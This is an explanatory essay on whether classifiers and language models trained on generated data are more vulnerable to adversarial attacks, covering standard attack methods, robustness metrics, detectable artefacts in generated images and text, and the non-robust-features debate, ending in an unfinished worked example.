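# Are models trained on generated data easier to attack?

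## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Generated data, which many papers call synthetic data, means training examples produced by a trained generative model (the generator), such as pictures from an image generator or text from a large language model. Its growing use has raised the question of whether models trained on it are easier to attack than models trained on real data. A generator may leave statistical patterns in its output that real photographs or human writing do not have. If another model learns those patterns, an attacker might be able to exploit them.

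Developers use generated data mostly because real data is scarce or expensive. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) gives three more reasons: human labellers make mistakes, some categories are rare, and generated records can replace sensitive personal ones.

Developers now train some models only on generated data. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, presents a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens (word fragments) generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and a family of language models trained on it, the largest with 13 billion parameters. More often, developers mix generated data with other data. Arcee AI trained its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens of curated web data and generated data, as Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues report in *Arcee Trinity Large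 Technical Report* (2026). In robotics, *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model for humanoid robots trained partly on about 300,000 robot movements, 827 hours in all, that video generators produced. The model was also trained on simulations, which count as rendered data, meaning data that comes from a graphics engine or a hand-written procedure. The claim about generators does not automatically extend to rendered data.

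Published findings seem to conflict. Image classifiers trained only on generated pictures have been more fragile in tests than ordinary ones, but the most attack-resistant classifiers are usually trained partly on generated pictures. Whether the findings really conflict depends on which models were trained in each study, how strong the attacks were, and what the models were compared with.

### How an attack works

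An image classifier uses the brightness values of a picture's pixels to score each possible label, then returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reprints the standard example, a picture of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after a change too faint to notice.

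That picture came from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also offered an explanation of why such a small change is enough. Take a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker raises every pixel value with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every one with a negative weight by ε. The total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average size of a weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, the total moves by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.015 (if the weights are of similar size), because most of the changes cancel out. Deep networks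 are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that the attacker may change any one pixel value. It should be small enough that the correct label stays the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, adopted 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Robustness figures measured at different budgets are not comparable.

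To find the right direction for each pixel in a deep network, the attacker uses the model's loss, written L(θ, x, y). This number measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about an input x whose true label is y. The gradient of the loss with respect to x, written ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel to make the model more wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of full size in that direction:

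x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

One step is cheap, but the gradient at the starting picture can be a poor guide to what happens further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and works out the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

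Here xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the size of each step. Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attacker can also restart from several random points within the budget and keep the most damaging result.

Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. Someone without that access can build adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the target. This is called a transfer attack. It can succeed because models with different designs or different training data often fail on the same altered input, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted.

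Text does not fit this scheme neatly, because a word can't be changed by an amount as small as 1/255. For language models, the attacks that matter most here are jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers measure jailbreaks by how often they succeed.

### Measuring resistance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. Strictly, an input should count towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every change the budget allows. Checking every change is infeasible for a large network, so testers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find failures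 that a weaker one missed.

PGD can be weak in ways that are easy to overlook. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to its fixed step size, which suits some models and not others, and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. If a developer multiplies all of a model's scores by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but its confidence in the correct ones becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the model looks robust when it is not.

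Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one keeps the usual loss and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so hiding them does not protect a model against it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They presented it as a minimum test for new defences, and a model that survives it may still fall to an attack designed for that model. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes that leaderboard as the most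 widely used benchmark of its kind.

Classifiers trained only on generated pictures tend to do worse on real test pictures even before anyone attacks them, as the comparisons in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) illustrate. Low robust accuracy might therefore reflect a model that was poor to begin with. To account for this, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* and call the result relative robustness.

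An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose that two classifiers face the same 1,000 real pictures.

| | Correct, unaltered | Correct, under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real pictures | 800 | 400 | 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Trained on generated pictures | 500 | 300 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |

The second model is weaker by robust accuracy but stronger by relative robustness, because the attack overturns a smaller share of its correct answers. Neither measure is enough alone. A broken classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a perfect relative robustness of 1, because no attack can change its answer. Relative robustness is also likely to be biased against models with low clean accuracy, since they probably get many of their correct answers by a narrow margin, and those are the easiest to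 overturn. Dividing by clean accuracy is a rough correction, and a comparison between models with equal clean accuracy would be more convincing.

### Cases that the claim runs together

"Trained on generated data" can mean that generated data replaces real data or is added to it. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, describe the mixture with a factor that runs from 0 (only generated pictures) to 1 (only real pictures). Mixing the two is more common than using generated data alone, according to *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* (2026). A model that also trains on real pictures has some chance to learn that the generator's patterns are unreliable. Adding generated data also usually makes the training set larger, so any benefit could come from the extra quantity.

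The training method matters at least as much. In standard training the developer adjusts θ to make the average loss on unaltered examples as small as possible. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts an attacker inside the procedure:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the change δ within the budget that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of training pictures with PGD and trains on the altered versions with their correct labels. This penalises reliance on any pattern that a small change can reverse, whether the pattern came from a camera or a generator. A generator's patterns might therefore do harm under standard training but very little under adversarial training. Adversarial training usually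 reduces clean accuracy somewhat.

Generators also differ in what they were trained on. Gowal and colleagues trained theirs on the classifier's own training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 pictures. Such a generator can recombine those pictures and fill in gaps between them, but it has no information beyond them. Singh and colleagues tested models trained on the output of large generators such as Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on pictures scraped from the web. These generators pass on information from far outside the classifier's task, along with any errors in the web data.

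Much of the apparent conflict comes from these two studies. In their main comparisons, Singh and colleagues mostly replace real data with generated data, use standard training, and use generators trained on web data. Gowal and colleagues add generated data to the real data, use adversarial training, and fit their generators to the original data. Because the studies differ in all three ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

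### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion, which needs testing as a premise in its own right:

1. Generated data has regularities, meaning statistical patterns that real data lacks or has only weakly.
2. A model trained on generated data uses those regularities to decide on its answers.
3. Small changes to an input, within the attacker's budget, can add, remove or reverse the regularities.
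4. The model is therefore easier to attack than one trained on real data.

Suppose, for example, that an image generator leaves a faint grid on its pictures of dogs and on no others. A classifier trained on the generator's output learns that a grid means "dog". Real photos have no grid, so this causes no obvious harm until an attacker adds a faint grid to a photo of a cat and the classifier labels it a dog.

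The argument could fail in this case if the generator left the same grid on every picture, whatever the label, because relying on the grid would not help the classifier tell dogs from cats. Measuring generated and real data side by side, or training a detector to tell them apart, can provide evidence for premise 1. But a successful detector shows only that a difference exists, and the argument depends on that difference correlating with the label.

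Testing premise 2 requires experiments on the trained model. Researchers could remove a regularity from the training data and train again, or insert it into real test pictures and see whether the answers change. Showing that a model could in principle rely on the wrong thing is not enough. Odunlami and colleagues consider a generator whose output misses part of the real data. They prove that a sufficiently flexible class of models can include one that is nearly optimal on generated inputs but wrong on almost all the real inputs the generator misses. They do not claim that ordinary training would find that model.

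Testing premise 3 requires comparing the size of the regularity with the budget. A faint grid might fit within a budget of 8/255 per pixel. A generator's habit of nearly always showing dogs facing the camera is also a regularity, but changing each pixel by at most 8/255 cannot change the dog's pose.

The conclusion is a comparison, so it can be false even if the first three premises are true. Models trained on real pictures are also easy to attack, and real data may contain just as many fragile patterns. A fair test would compare models with the same design, training method and training set size, and with similar clean accuracy, using an attack as strict as AutoAttack. Even a clear gap would not prove that regularities caused it. Generated pictures may also be less varied than real ones or have more wrong labels, and either fault could make a model easier to attack even if premises 1 to 3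 were false.

A stronger version of the claim adds that an attacker benefits from knowing which generator the developer used. Any gain should appear in transfer attacks rather than white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker already has the model and its gradients and can learn little more from the generator. In a transfer attack, an attacker with the same generator could produce a similar training set, train a stand-in model on it, and use adversarial examples built on the stand-in against the target. The stronger claim is supported if those examples succeed more often than ones built with the same budget and effort on a stand-in trained with a different generator or with real data.

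## Measurements of how generated data differs from real data

The most direct test of premise 1, that generated data has regularities, is to train a classifier whose only job is to say whether an example is real or generated. If both kinds of data followed the same distribution, no classifier could beat 50% on new examples. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If a classifier is right 98% of the time, the distance is at least 0.96.

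### Telling real pictures from generated ones

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The ImageNet classifiers were trained on 100,000 real and 100,000 generated pictures, then tested on 50,000 new pictures of each kind. The paper also tested whether classifiers could tell one generator's pictures from another's. The ranges below cover three standard classifier designs, and guessing would score 50% in every row.

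| Pictures to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two sets from the same generator | 50.1–50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 and the generator U-ViT | 98.0–99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 and the generator EDM | 89.4–98.4% |
| ImageNet (256 pixels wide) and U-ViT-H/2 | 98.1–99.95% |
| ImageNet (512 pixels wide) and EDM2-XXL | 86.4–99.7% |
| U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, two generators of similar quality | 86.1–99.7% |
| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL, the smallest and largest of one family | 57.4–74.9% |

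In the first row, a control, the classifiers did not find differences where there were none. Accuracy was above 98% in most of the comparisons with real pictures, and it reached 100% when You and colleagues used all of ImageNet and 1.28 million generated pictures.

The last two rows suggest that the patterns have little to do with how good a picture looks. U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 have almost the same score on FID, the usual measure of picture quality, and 19 graduate students who tried to tell their pictures apart did about as well as guessing, but the classifiers could do it easily. The classifiers were much less accurate on the two EDM2 models, which differ clearly in FID but share a design and a training method. So a generator's design and training seem to affect the patterns more than its size does, and using a larger model of the same family will not necessarily remove them.

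You et al. started their CIFAR-10 classifiers from a network already trained on ImageNet. When they trained the classifiers from scratch, accuracy fell to between 53% and 57%. The difference exists, but a network without that earlier training could barely detect it in 32-by-32-pixel images. This matters because CIFAR-10 is a standard test bed for adversarial training with generated images, including in work by Gowal et al.

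To locate the difference, You and colleagues cropped the ImageNet pictures. The classifier reached 99.8% accuracy from only the central 16 by 16 pixels, so it did not need to see an odd pose or a badly drawn hand. They then used the Fourier transform to split the pictures into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. The classifier had trouble only with the lowest band, up to 10 cycles across the picture. It did well on each of the other bands alone (10–30, 30–50, 50–100 and above 100), so the generator had apparently learned broad shapes well and fine detail badly. A small perturbation can more plausibly add or remove faint detail than broad shapes, which gives some support to premise 3, although this experiment did not measure the differences against an attacker's budget.

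These patterns also vary from one generator to another. *GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected over a million generated pictures from eight generators and trained a separate detector for each. Every detector scored between 98.8% and 99.9% on its own generator, but many scored close to 50% on the others. The detector for Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 99.7% on version 1.5 but 54.9% on Midjourney.

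High scores like these may partly reflect how someone prepared the files, because real and generated pictures often come in different formats and sizes. In *GenImage*, for instance, Midjourney's pictures are 1,024 pixels wide, while those from BigGAN, an older generator, are 128. The control in You and colleagues' study does not rule this out, since both of its sets came from the same pipeline. Better evidence comes from patterns that researchers have traced to a particular step in generation.

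### Where the patterns in pictures come from

The best understood cause is upsampling. Many generators first compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it, often by putting zeros between the values and running a filter over the result. For example, a row of equal values, 5, 5, 5, becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5. A filter that keeps each value and adds half of each neighbour turns this back into an even row of 5s. But the generator learns its filter from data. If it learns to add 0.45 of each neighbour instead of 0.5, the row becomes 5, 4.5, 5, 4.5, 5, which is a faint stripe pattern. In two dimensions this makes a grid pattern, which shows up in the Fourier transform as a set of sharp peaks.

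*Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) found strong distortions of this kind, mainly at high frequencies, in generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network, the generator, makes pictures while a second, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, notes that both common upsampling methods can leave such artefacts. Classifiers built by You and colleagues also recognised pictures from the advanced GAN StyleGAN-XL with at least 96.9% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the discriminator does not train the artefacts away because the generator keeps changing, whereas a later classifier can be trained on pictures from a finished generator.

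Diffusion models have similar traces if they include an upsampling step. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion include one because they work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then enlarges. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, removed the visible content from 1,000 pictures per generator and averaged what was left. They found spectral peaks at multiples of 1/4 of the sampling frequency for two latent diffusion models that enlarge by a factor of 4, and at multiples of 1/8 for a third that enlarges by a factor of 8. This match between peak position and upsampling factor is good evidence that upsampling causes the peaks.

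In other diffusion models the grid is faint or absent. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best existing detector caught 99.7% of the GAN pictures but only 25.7% of the diffusion pictures. A detector retrained on diffusion pictures separated them from real ones almost perfectly, which shows that the diffusion models had also left traces, though different ones from those the older detectors had learned.

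Generated images often have the wrong balance of frequencies. In real photographs, power falls off with frequency f roughly as 1/f². Corvi and colleagues found that most generators depart from this curve at middle and high frequencies. GANs tend to put too much power into the highest frequencies, while the diffusion models that Ricker and colleagues studied put in too little there. They attribute this to the training objective of diffusion models, which favours pictures that look right over exact fine detail. Researchers disagree about the cause in GANs. Some point to upsampling, others to a bias in the network's layers or to weak feedback from the discriminator.

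Generated pictures also lack the noise that a camera sensor adds, and *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) uses this difference to detect them. In latent diffusion models, the compression step helps explain the missing noise. Sensor noise is random, so a compact code can't store it, and the decoder fills in something close to an average, which is smoother. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) examined the parts of photographs that an AI editing tool was supposed to leave unchanged, and attributed 97% of the change in their frequencies to compression and decoding.

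The lack of sensor noise in generated pictures doesn't fit premise 1 neatly, because the noise is a pattern found only in real data. A model trained on generated pictures cannot learn to rely on that noise. It might still be fragile because it was never trained on noisy pictures, but that would be a different weakness from the one in the argument.

Finally, a generator can copy a pattern from its own training data. Corvi and colleagues found the 8-by-8 grid of JPEG compression in pictures from two diffusion models, and traced it to training photographs saved as JPEGs at the same quality setting. The grid counts as a regularity when the pictures are compared with uncompressed photographs, but not when they are compared only with those training photographs.

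### Current image generators

*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) found that grid patterns, visible as peaks in an image's spectrum, still appear in the output of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. The paper's detector only adds up the strength of the spectrum at the points of an 8-by-8 grid. At a 5% false alarm rate, it flagged every picture from Midjourney and Flux 1.1 Pro and 98.5% of those from DALL·E 3, but only 53.6% of those from the older SDXL.

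Mandelli and colleagues then erased the peaks and ran more complex detectors on the altered pictures. One detector lost nearly half of its detections on average, but most of the detectors were hardly affected, so they must have relied on something other than the peaks. Similarly, a model trained on generated pictures need not learn the pattern easiest for a researcher to plot.

The balance of frequencies in generated images seems to have changed. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) reports that images from Google's Nano Banana Pro have more high-frequency power than real images, which makes them look artificially sharp. Ricker and colleagues had found less high-frequency power than in real images when they studied earlier diffusion models. The newer measurement covers scientific figures, not photographs, so the two results don't reliably show a change over time. They do suggest that generated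 images are not always too smooth.

Pictures from newer generators may also be harder to detect. *DailyBench* (2026) tested detectors on a collection of pictures from recent models and found that they did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 than on several later generators. The later generators may leave weaker traces, or they may leave different traces that the detectors weren't trained to find, as happened when diffusion models replaced GANs. Retraining the detectors on the new pictures would help show which explanation is right.

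These findings concern pictures that have barely been altered since they were generated. Corvi and colleagues showed that resizing, blurring or strong JPEG compression can hide the grid, and developers often resize and crop training pictures. Some traces survive such treatment. You and colleagues shrank the EDM2-XXL pictures from 512 to 256 pixels and trained on random crops, and their classifiers still sorted pictures from ImageNet and three generators with at least 98.1% accuracy.

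### Text

Language models write differently enough that a classifier can usually tell which one produced a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers per model correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The study did not compare the models with people, but if all five write differently, at most one can match the distribution of human writing.

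To identify the cues, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the answers and trained the classifier again on what remained.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Its words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Its letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only its formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists | 73.1% |
| Another model's paraphrase of it | 91.4% |
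| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice accounts for much of the difference between models. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The results for paraphrases and translations show that the models also differ in content and level of detail. Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words made little difference. The classifier could tell which of two such settings the same model had used with at most 59.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

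Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model picks up these habits from generated training data. They trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies' answers apart with 98.9% accuracy. When they trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling their answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

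This goes further than the picture studies because it shows a trained model picking up regularities from a generator. But a language model is trained to imitate text, so it was bound to copy the style along with the content. The experiment is not enough to establish premise 2, because it does not show whether style affects a decision that an attacker cares about, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request.

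### Lost variety and repeated training

Generated data can also differ from real data in what it leaves out. In Sun and colleagues' tests, two answers from one model to the same prompt shared more words than answers from two different models (0.66 against 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1). *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) found that some models produce much more uniform text than others. A million examples from one generator may therefore contain less variety than a developer would expect.

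Rare cases are the most likely to disappear from generated data, and chance alone can remove them. Suppose one training picture in 1,000 shows a rare breed of dog, and a generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. A set of 1,000 generated pictures has a 37% chance of containing no dog of that breed. If each new generator trains only on the previous generator's 1,000 pictures, the breed cannot return once it is missing. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Real generators don't reproduce frequencies perfectly, and one that favours typical pictures would lose the breed sooner.

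When each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before, quality and variety gradually decline until the model is of little use. This is called model collapse. You and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on such loops, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov and colleagues, and *Self-consuming generative models go MAD*, by Alemohammad and colleagues. You and colleagues attribute the collapse to the mismatch that their classifiers detect. Each generator's output differs a little from its training data, and the next generator trains on that output.

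Collapse depends on throwing the earlier data away, so training on generated data does not always cause it. If each generator shifts some property of the data, such as average sharpness, by a fixed amount b, then replacing the data every round produces a shift of 100b after 100 rounds. If every round instead adds an equally large batch to everything collected before, counting the real data as the first batch, the k-th batch shifts the average of the whole collection by only b/k, and the total shift after 100 rounds is about 4.2b. The real pictures also stay in the collection, so the rare breed cannot vanish from it. This calculation is simplified, but it agrees with the remedy Alemohammad and colleagues used, which was to include real examples in every generation's training data.

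You and colleagues found the same contrast in a single round. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on pictures from EDM, a generator trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy gradually fell as they replaced more of the real pictures with generated ones, and even three times as many generated pictures could not make up for having no real ones. When they kept the real pictures and added generated ones, accuracy usually rose. In a harder version with only four labelled pictures per class, the error rate was 4.90% with real data, 5.94% with generated data in its place and 4.68% with both. These figures are for unaltered test pictures, so they don't directly measure resistance to attacks. But a single round is the more relevant case here, because the image classifiers in this dispute mostly learn from one generator's output and not from a long chain of generators.

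### Patterns that do not depend on the label

Premise 1 is well supported for the generators that researchers have tested. But premise 2 also requires the patterns to correlate with the label, which even near-perfect detection of generated data cannot establish.

In an extreme case, a generator could be perfect except that 20 particular brightness values in every picture are even numbers. A detector that checks those values would almost never be wrong, since only about one real photograph in a million would have this pattern by chance. An attacker could add or remove the pattern by changing values by 1/255, far below the usual budget. Premises 1 and 3 would then be true, but premise 2 would be false because every generated picture has the pattern, whatever its label.

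The studies by You and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues both pool pictures of all classes, so their headline accuracies cannot show whether a pattern is more common under one label than another. Zhu and colleagues say that networks trained to name objects tend to focus on a picture's content, while the same networks trained to spot generated pictures focus on other patterns.

Some of these patterns are probably more useful to a classifier than others. The decoder processes every picture the same way, so its upsampling grid is likely to appear on both cats and dogs. Errors in fine detail could vary more with the subject, because a long-haired dog has far more fine texture to get wrong than a smooth-coated one. If a generator blurs or sharpens fur differently from breed to breed, a classifier could learn to use that difference to tell breeds apart.

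## How a regularity in the data could become a weakness in the model

If a classifier tells dog breeds apart by the way a generator blurs their fur, an attacker might be able to exploit that. Generated data could also make a classifier fragile in other ways. There are at least four possible mechanisms, and we would expect different results from each.

### Four possible mechanisms

The argument as stated depends on learned artefacts, such as a faint grid that a generator leaves only on pictures of dogs.

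Generated data may also lack noise and variety. Real photographs show each kind of object with many slight variations, including random sensor noise, so a rule that depended on very faint details would fail on some photographs. If generated pictures are smoother and more alike, training on them does less to teach a classifier to ignore small changes, and it may rely too heavily on faint details, even ones that real pictures share. However, Gowal and colleagues credit the diversity of their generated pictures for gains in adversarial training.

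A generator can pass on its errors too. If a developer asks for pictures of cranes, meaning the machines, and the generator sometimes draws the birds, the training set has wrong labels. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how random wrong labels can make a classifier fragile. The classifier had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise added to the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule based on brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's label for almost every test picture. To match a wrong label, the network has to label one picture differently from others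 that are nearly identical, so a tiny change to a picture can change its label. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Finally, the cause may simply be a mismatch between the generated pictures and the real ones. The classifier would then get fewer real pictures right, and many of those only by a narrow margin, so clean and robust accuracy would fall together. A classifier trained on drawings and tested on photographs would have the same problem.

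| Mechanism | What should repair the model | Would knowing the generator help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned artefacts | Removing the artefacts from the training pictures | Yes |
| Missing noise and variety | Adding noise or more varied pictures | Probably little |
| Inherited errors | Correcting the labels | Yes, if the errors are systematic |
| Plain mismatch | Training on pictures closer to the real ones | Probably little |

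Testing the model on new generated pictures would help to distinguish a mismatch between generated and real pictures from reliance on an artefact. If mismatch is the only problem, the model should resist attacks on generated pictures about as well as an ordinary model resists attacks on real ones. If the model relies on an artefact, it should be easy to attack on both kinds of picture. Several mechanisms could also operate at once.

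### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. Learned artefacts would be a special case of such patterns.

In their definition, a feature f is any number that one can compute from a picture, such as a score for how furry it looks, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

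average of [ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it unreliable. Standard training does not penalize the use of such features, because they reduce the loss on unaltered pictures as well as other features do.

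To test whether real data contains such regularities, Ilyas and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 training pictures and used an ordinary classifier to build adversarial examples. For instance, they might alter a picture of a dog very slightly so that the classifier called it a cat, then store it with the label "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested that classifier on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

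When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time. Guessing would score 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. A classifier that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs cats and fail the test, but the new classifier still scored 43.7%. It must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps with real pictures. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

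Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that in the random version, an attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may add a trace of visible cat features as well as non-robust ones. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features, and it reached 23.5% on the random version, so robust features could explain part of the 63.3%. The same test on the fixed version gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed version is better evidence.

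Nakkiran objected that not every adversarial example works this way, and built attacks that pushed one network towards a wrong answer while keeping ten others on the right one. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, the new classifier scored 2.5% on ordinary pictures, so it had learned nothing useful from the changes. Nakkiran also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature too loose, because every dataset has features that meet it.

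In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are flaws of a particular model. They claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and account for some of the fragility. They described a classifier that gives a large weight to a feature that doesn't help classify natural images. An attacker could easily exploit that feature, but a new classifier trained on the resulting adversarial examples would do badly on natural images.

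A generator's artefact is a useful non-robust feature in generated data but is useless in real data. To test whether attacks exploit such artefacts, one could repeat the relabelling experiment with a classifier trained on generated pictures. If they do, a new classifier trained on the relabelled pictures should do well on generated test pictures and badly on real ones. The attacks should also transfer more often to other models trained on the same generator's output than to models trained on real data.

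Inherited errors can spread in a similar way. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered pictures labeled only with another model's wrong answers, and the new model still learned to classify the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a model's wrong answers reflect the features it relies on. If a model labels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a new model trained on its answers learns the same association.

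The training method also affects which features become weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers trained with labels, then used them to train models by four methods, three of which do not use labels. With every method, models trained on robust features reached at least 79% of the accuracy of models trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. For non-robust features, the figure fell as low as 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between models trained by different methods. Generated data may therefore harm some kinds of model more than others, and Singh and colleagues did find the greatest fragility in models trained with labels.

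These results weaken the step from premises 1–3 to the conclusion, because they suggest that real data is also full of fragile patterns. When Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on a classifier trained in the standard way on real CIFAR-10 pictures, its robust accuracy was 0.00%, which generated data cannot make worse. A comparison between classifiers with standard training can therefore show a difference only at attack budgets small enough that the one trained on real data still gets some answers right.

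Changing the data can still affect robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained classifier used, and standard training on these images produced a classifier with some resistance to attack. Li and colleagues found that the effect was small under stricter testing. One such classifier kept 14.35% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% under AutoAttack, well below what adversarial training achieves.

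### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a faint artefact can dominate a classifier. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and each picture consists of two independent numbers, feature A and feature B. Feature A is a real property, such as the shape of an animal's ears. It averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B is an artefact. In generated pictures it averages +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.02. In real pictures it has the same standard deviation but averages 0 in both classes.

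The best linear rule weights each feature by its average (for class +1) divided by its variance. On generated data the weights are

A: 1 ÷ 1² = 1
B: 0.1 ÷ 0.02² = 250

The rule adds A to 250 times B and outputs +1 if the total is positive. B gets a large weight because it is consistent. Its averages are small, but they are five standard deviations from zero, while A's are only one.

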